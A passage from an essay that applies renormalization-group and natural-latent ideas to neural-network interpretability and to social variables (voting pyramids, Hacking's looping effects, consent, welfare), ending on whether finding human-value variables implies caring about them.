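Some researchers hope to use RG to find which variables a network contains, but they first need a notion of scale. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) applies RG to grokking, in which a network starts handling new examples correctly long after it has memorized its training data. The paper notes that hidden neurons have no positions and that swapping them changes nothing, so there is no lattice on which to form blocks. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) instead ranks patterns of activity by how much they vary over the data and removes the weakest, much as Meshulam and colleagues did with mouse neurons.

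*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* says there is probably no single correct coarse-graining scheme, since the scale could be a network's depth, the length of text it processes, or something else. It gives the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into features, as an example of a tool with adjustable resolution. A small autoencoder may have one feature for scientists, while a larger one has separate features for Einstein and Turing. Similarly, a researcher might find one feature for welfare with a small autoencoder and five with a larger one, and would need further evidence to tell which of these features the network uses.

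### Voting blocks

In some social systems, people do the coarse-graining themselves. Since the 1980s, the physicist Serge Galam has studied elections in which small groups choose representatives, who then form groups and choose their own representatives. Yang (2024), in *Renormalization group theory in physics and general science*, describes this kind of model as a bottom-up pyramid that ends with one winner.

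Suppose voters form random groups of three, and each group elects its majority's choice. If a share $p$ supports a party at one level, the expected share at the next is

$$p'=p^3+3p^2(1-p).$$

A party that starts with 45% support falls to 43%, 39% and 34% over three levels. After eight levels, which require 6,561 voters, its chance of winning is below 0.1%. The two sides have equal chances only if each starts with 50% support.

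Groups of four can tie two-two. If a tie keeps the current party in power, a challenger needs at least three votes in a group, so $p'=p^4+4p^3(1-p)$. The threshold is now $(1+\sqrt{13})/6$, or about 77%. A challenger with 70% support has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning after six levels.

This is a real RG flow, but the electoral rules determine the position of its unstable fixed point. Changing the coarse-graining rule for a magnet can move the fixed point without changing the magnet, whereas changing a country's voting rule may change its government. The result also depends on how voters are grouped. If nine voters are divided into three districts of three, four of them can win two districts if they are split evenly between those two, but only one if three of them live in the same district.

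Yang notes that the RG procedure does not itself ensure that a model describes an economy or an organism, so researchers outside physics have to impose the right constraints by hand. In an election, the constraints come from the constitution. The winner is an objective fact that any visitor could discover, but it depends on the constitution as well as on the voters' opinions.

### Classifications that change people

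The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that people, unlike atoms, may change when they learn how others classify them. Experts then have to revise the classification, which can change people again. Hacking called this a looping effect. One of his examples was multiple personality. The first patients in the wave of diagnoses that began around 1970 had two or three personalities each, and within about a decade the average was 17. Patients had learned how people with the diagnosis were supposed to behave, and doctors adjusted their descriptions to fit the new patients.

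Looping undermines the translation theorem's assumption that both agents make the same predictions about the same observations. Doctors in two countries may soon observe different kinds of patients if they publicize different classifications.

Some loops stabilize. Suppose a school randomly labels half its pupils gifted, and teachers give those pupils more help, so they do better. Even a visitor with no interest in the label will find that it predicts exam results. If the other half had received the label, it would have predicted results equally well. The label is a real variable of the school as a whole, including its teachers, but the pupils' abilities did not determine who received it.

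This suggests a modest version of premise (4) for social variables. They can belong to the system rather than to an outside observer, provided the system includes the people who use the classification.

### Histories and individuals

Consent depends on the past. Two signed contracts may be physically identical even though one person signed freely and the other signed under threat. If the threat has left no trace, no summary of the present can distinguish them, but the difference still matters to the people who signed.

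Averaging also removes differences between individuals. Suppose welfare varies independently from person to person with a standard deviation of 5 points. The averages of blocks of 10,000 people then have a standard deviation of 0.05 points. People within each block are as unequal as before, but the coarse-grained description omits the inequality that someone concerned with fairness wants to know about.

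Wentworth and Lorell use dogs to illustrate a natural latent that covers many individuals. The latent contains the general properties of dogs and leaves out the details of any particular dog, which may matter most to its owner. A defender can reply that an individual dog can also be a natural latent if the observations are sightings of that dog on different days, since they share its markings, habits and temperament.

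That is a good reply, and it also applies to friends. But it treats a friend as a pattern that a perfect copy would share. Many people would object to someone secretly replacing their friend with such a copy, even if nobody could ever detect the exchange. So what they value depends on whether the person is the original friend, and later observations do not contain that information.

### Finding a variable and caring about it

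Even if every capable mind could find variables for welfare, consent and friendship, some minds might not value them. A swindler has to keep track of whom a victim trusts, and a torturer has to recognize pain. Both may understand these variables as well as anyone.

Finding the variables also does not settle which of them people care about. Pleasure, health and getting what one wants often rise and fall together, and philosophers disagree about which of them makes up welfare. Accurate measurements of all three might not resolve that disagreement. The choice can have practical consequences. For example, patients' satisfaction ratings may be a good guide to the quality of their care until hospitals receive bonuses for high ratings, which give staff a reason to raise the ratings without improving the care.

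An observer can study what people care about through what they choose, what they regret and what they say after reflection. An alien could in principle learn this way that humans value consent, and even work out fairly precisely what they mean by it. But the alien would have to ask what humans value, which is a different question from which variables best summarize the world.

This limits how much natural latents can help De Blanc's agent, whose goal refers to atoms that may be missing from its new model of the world. If the goal had referred to a natural latent, the agent might have been able to carry it over into the new model, but the same would be true of a harmful goal.
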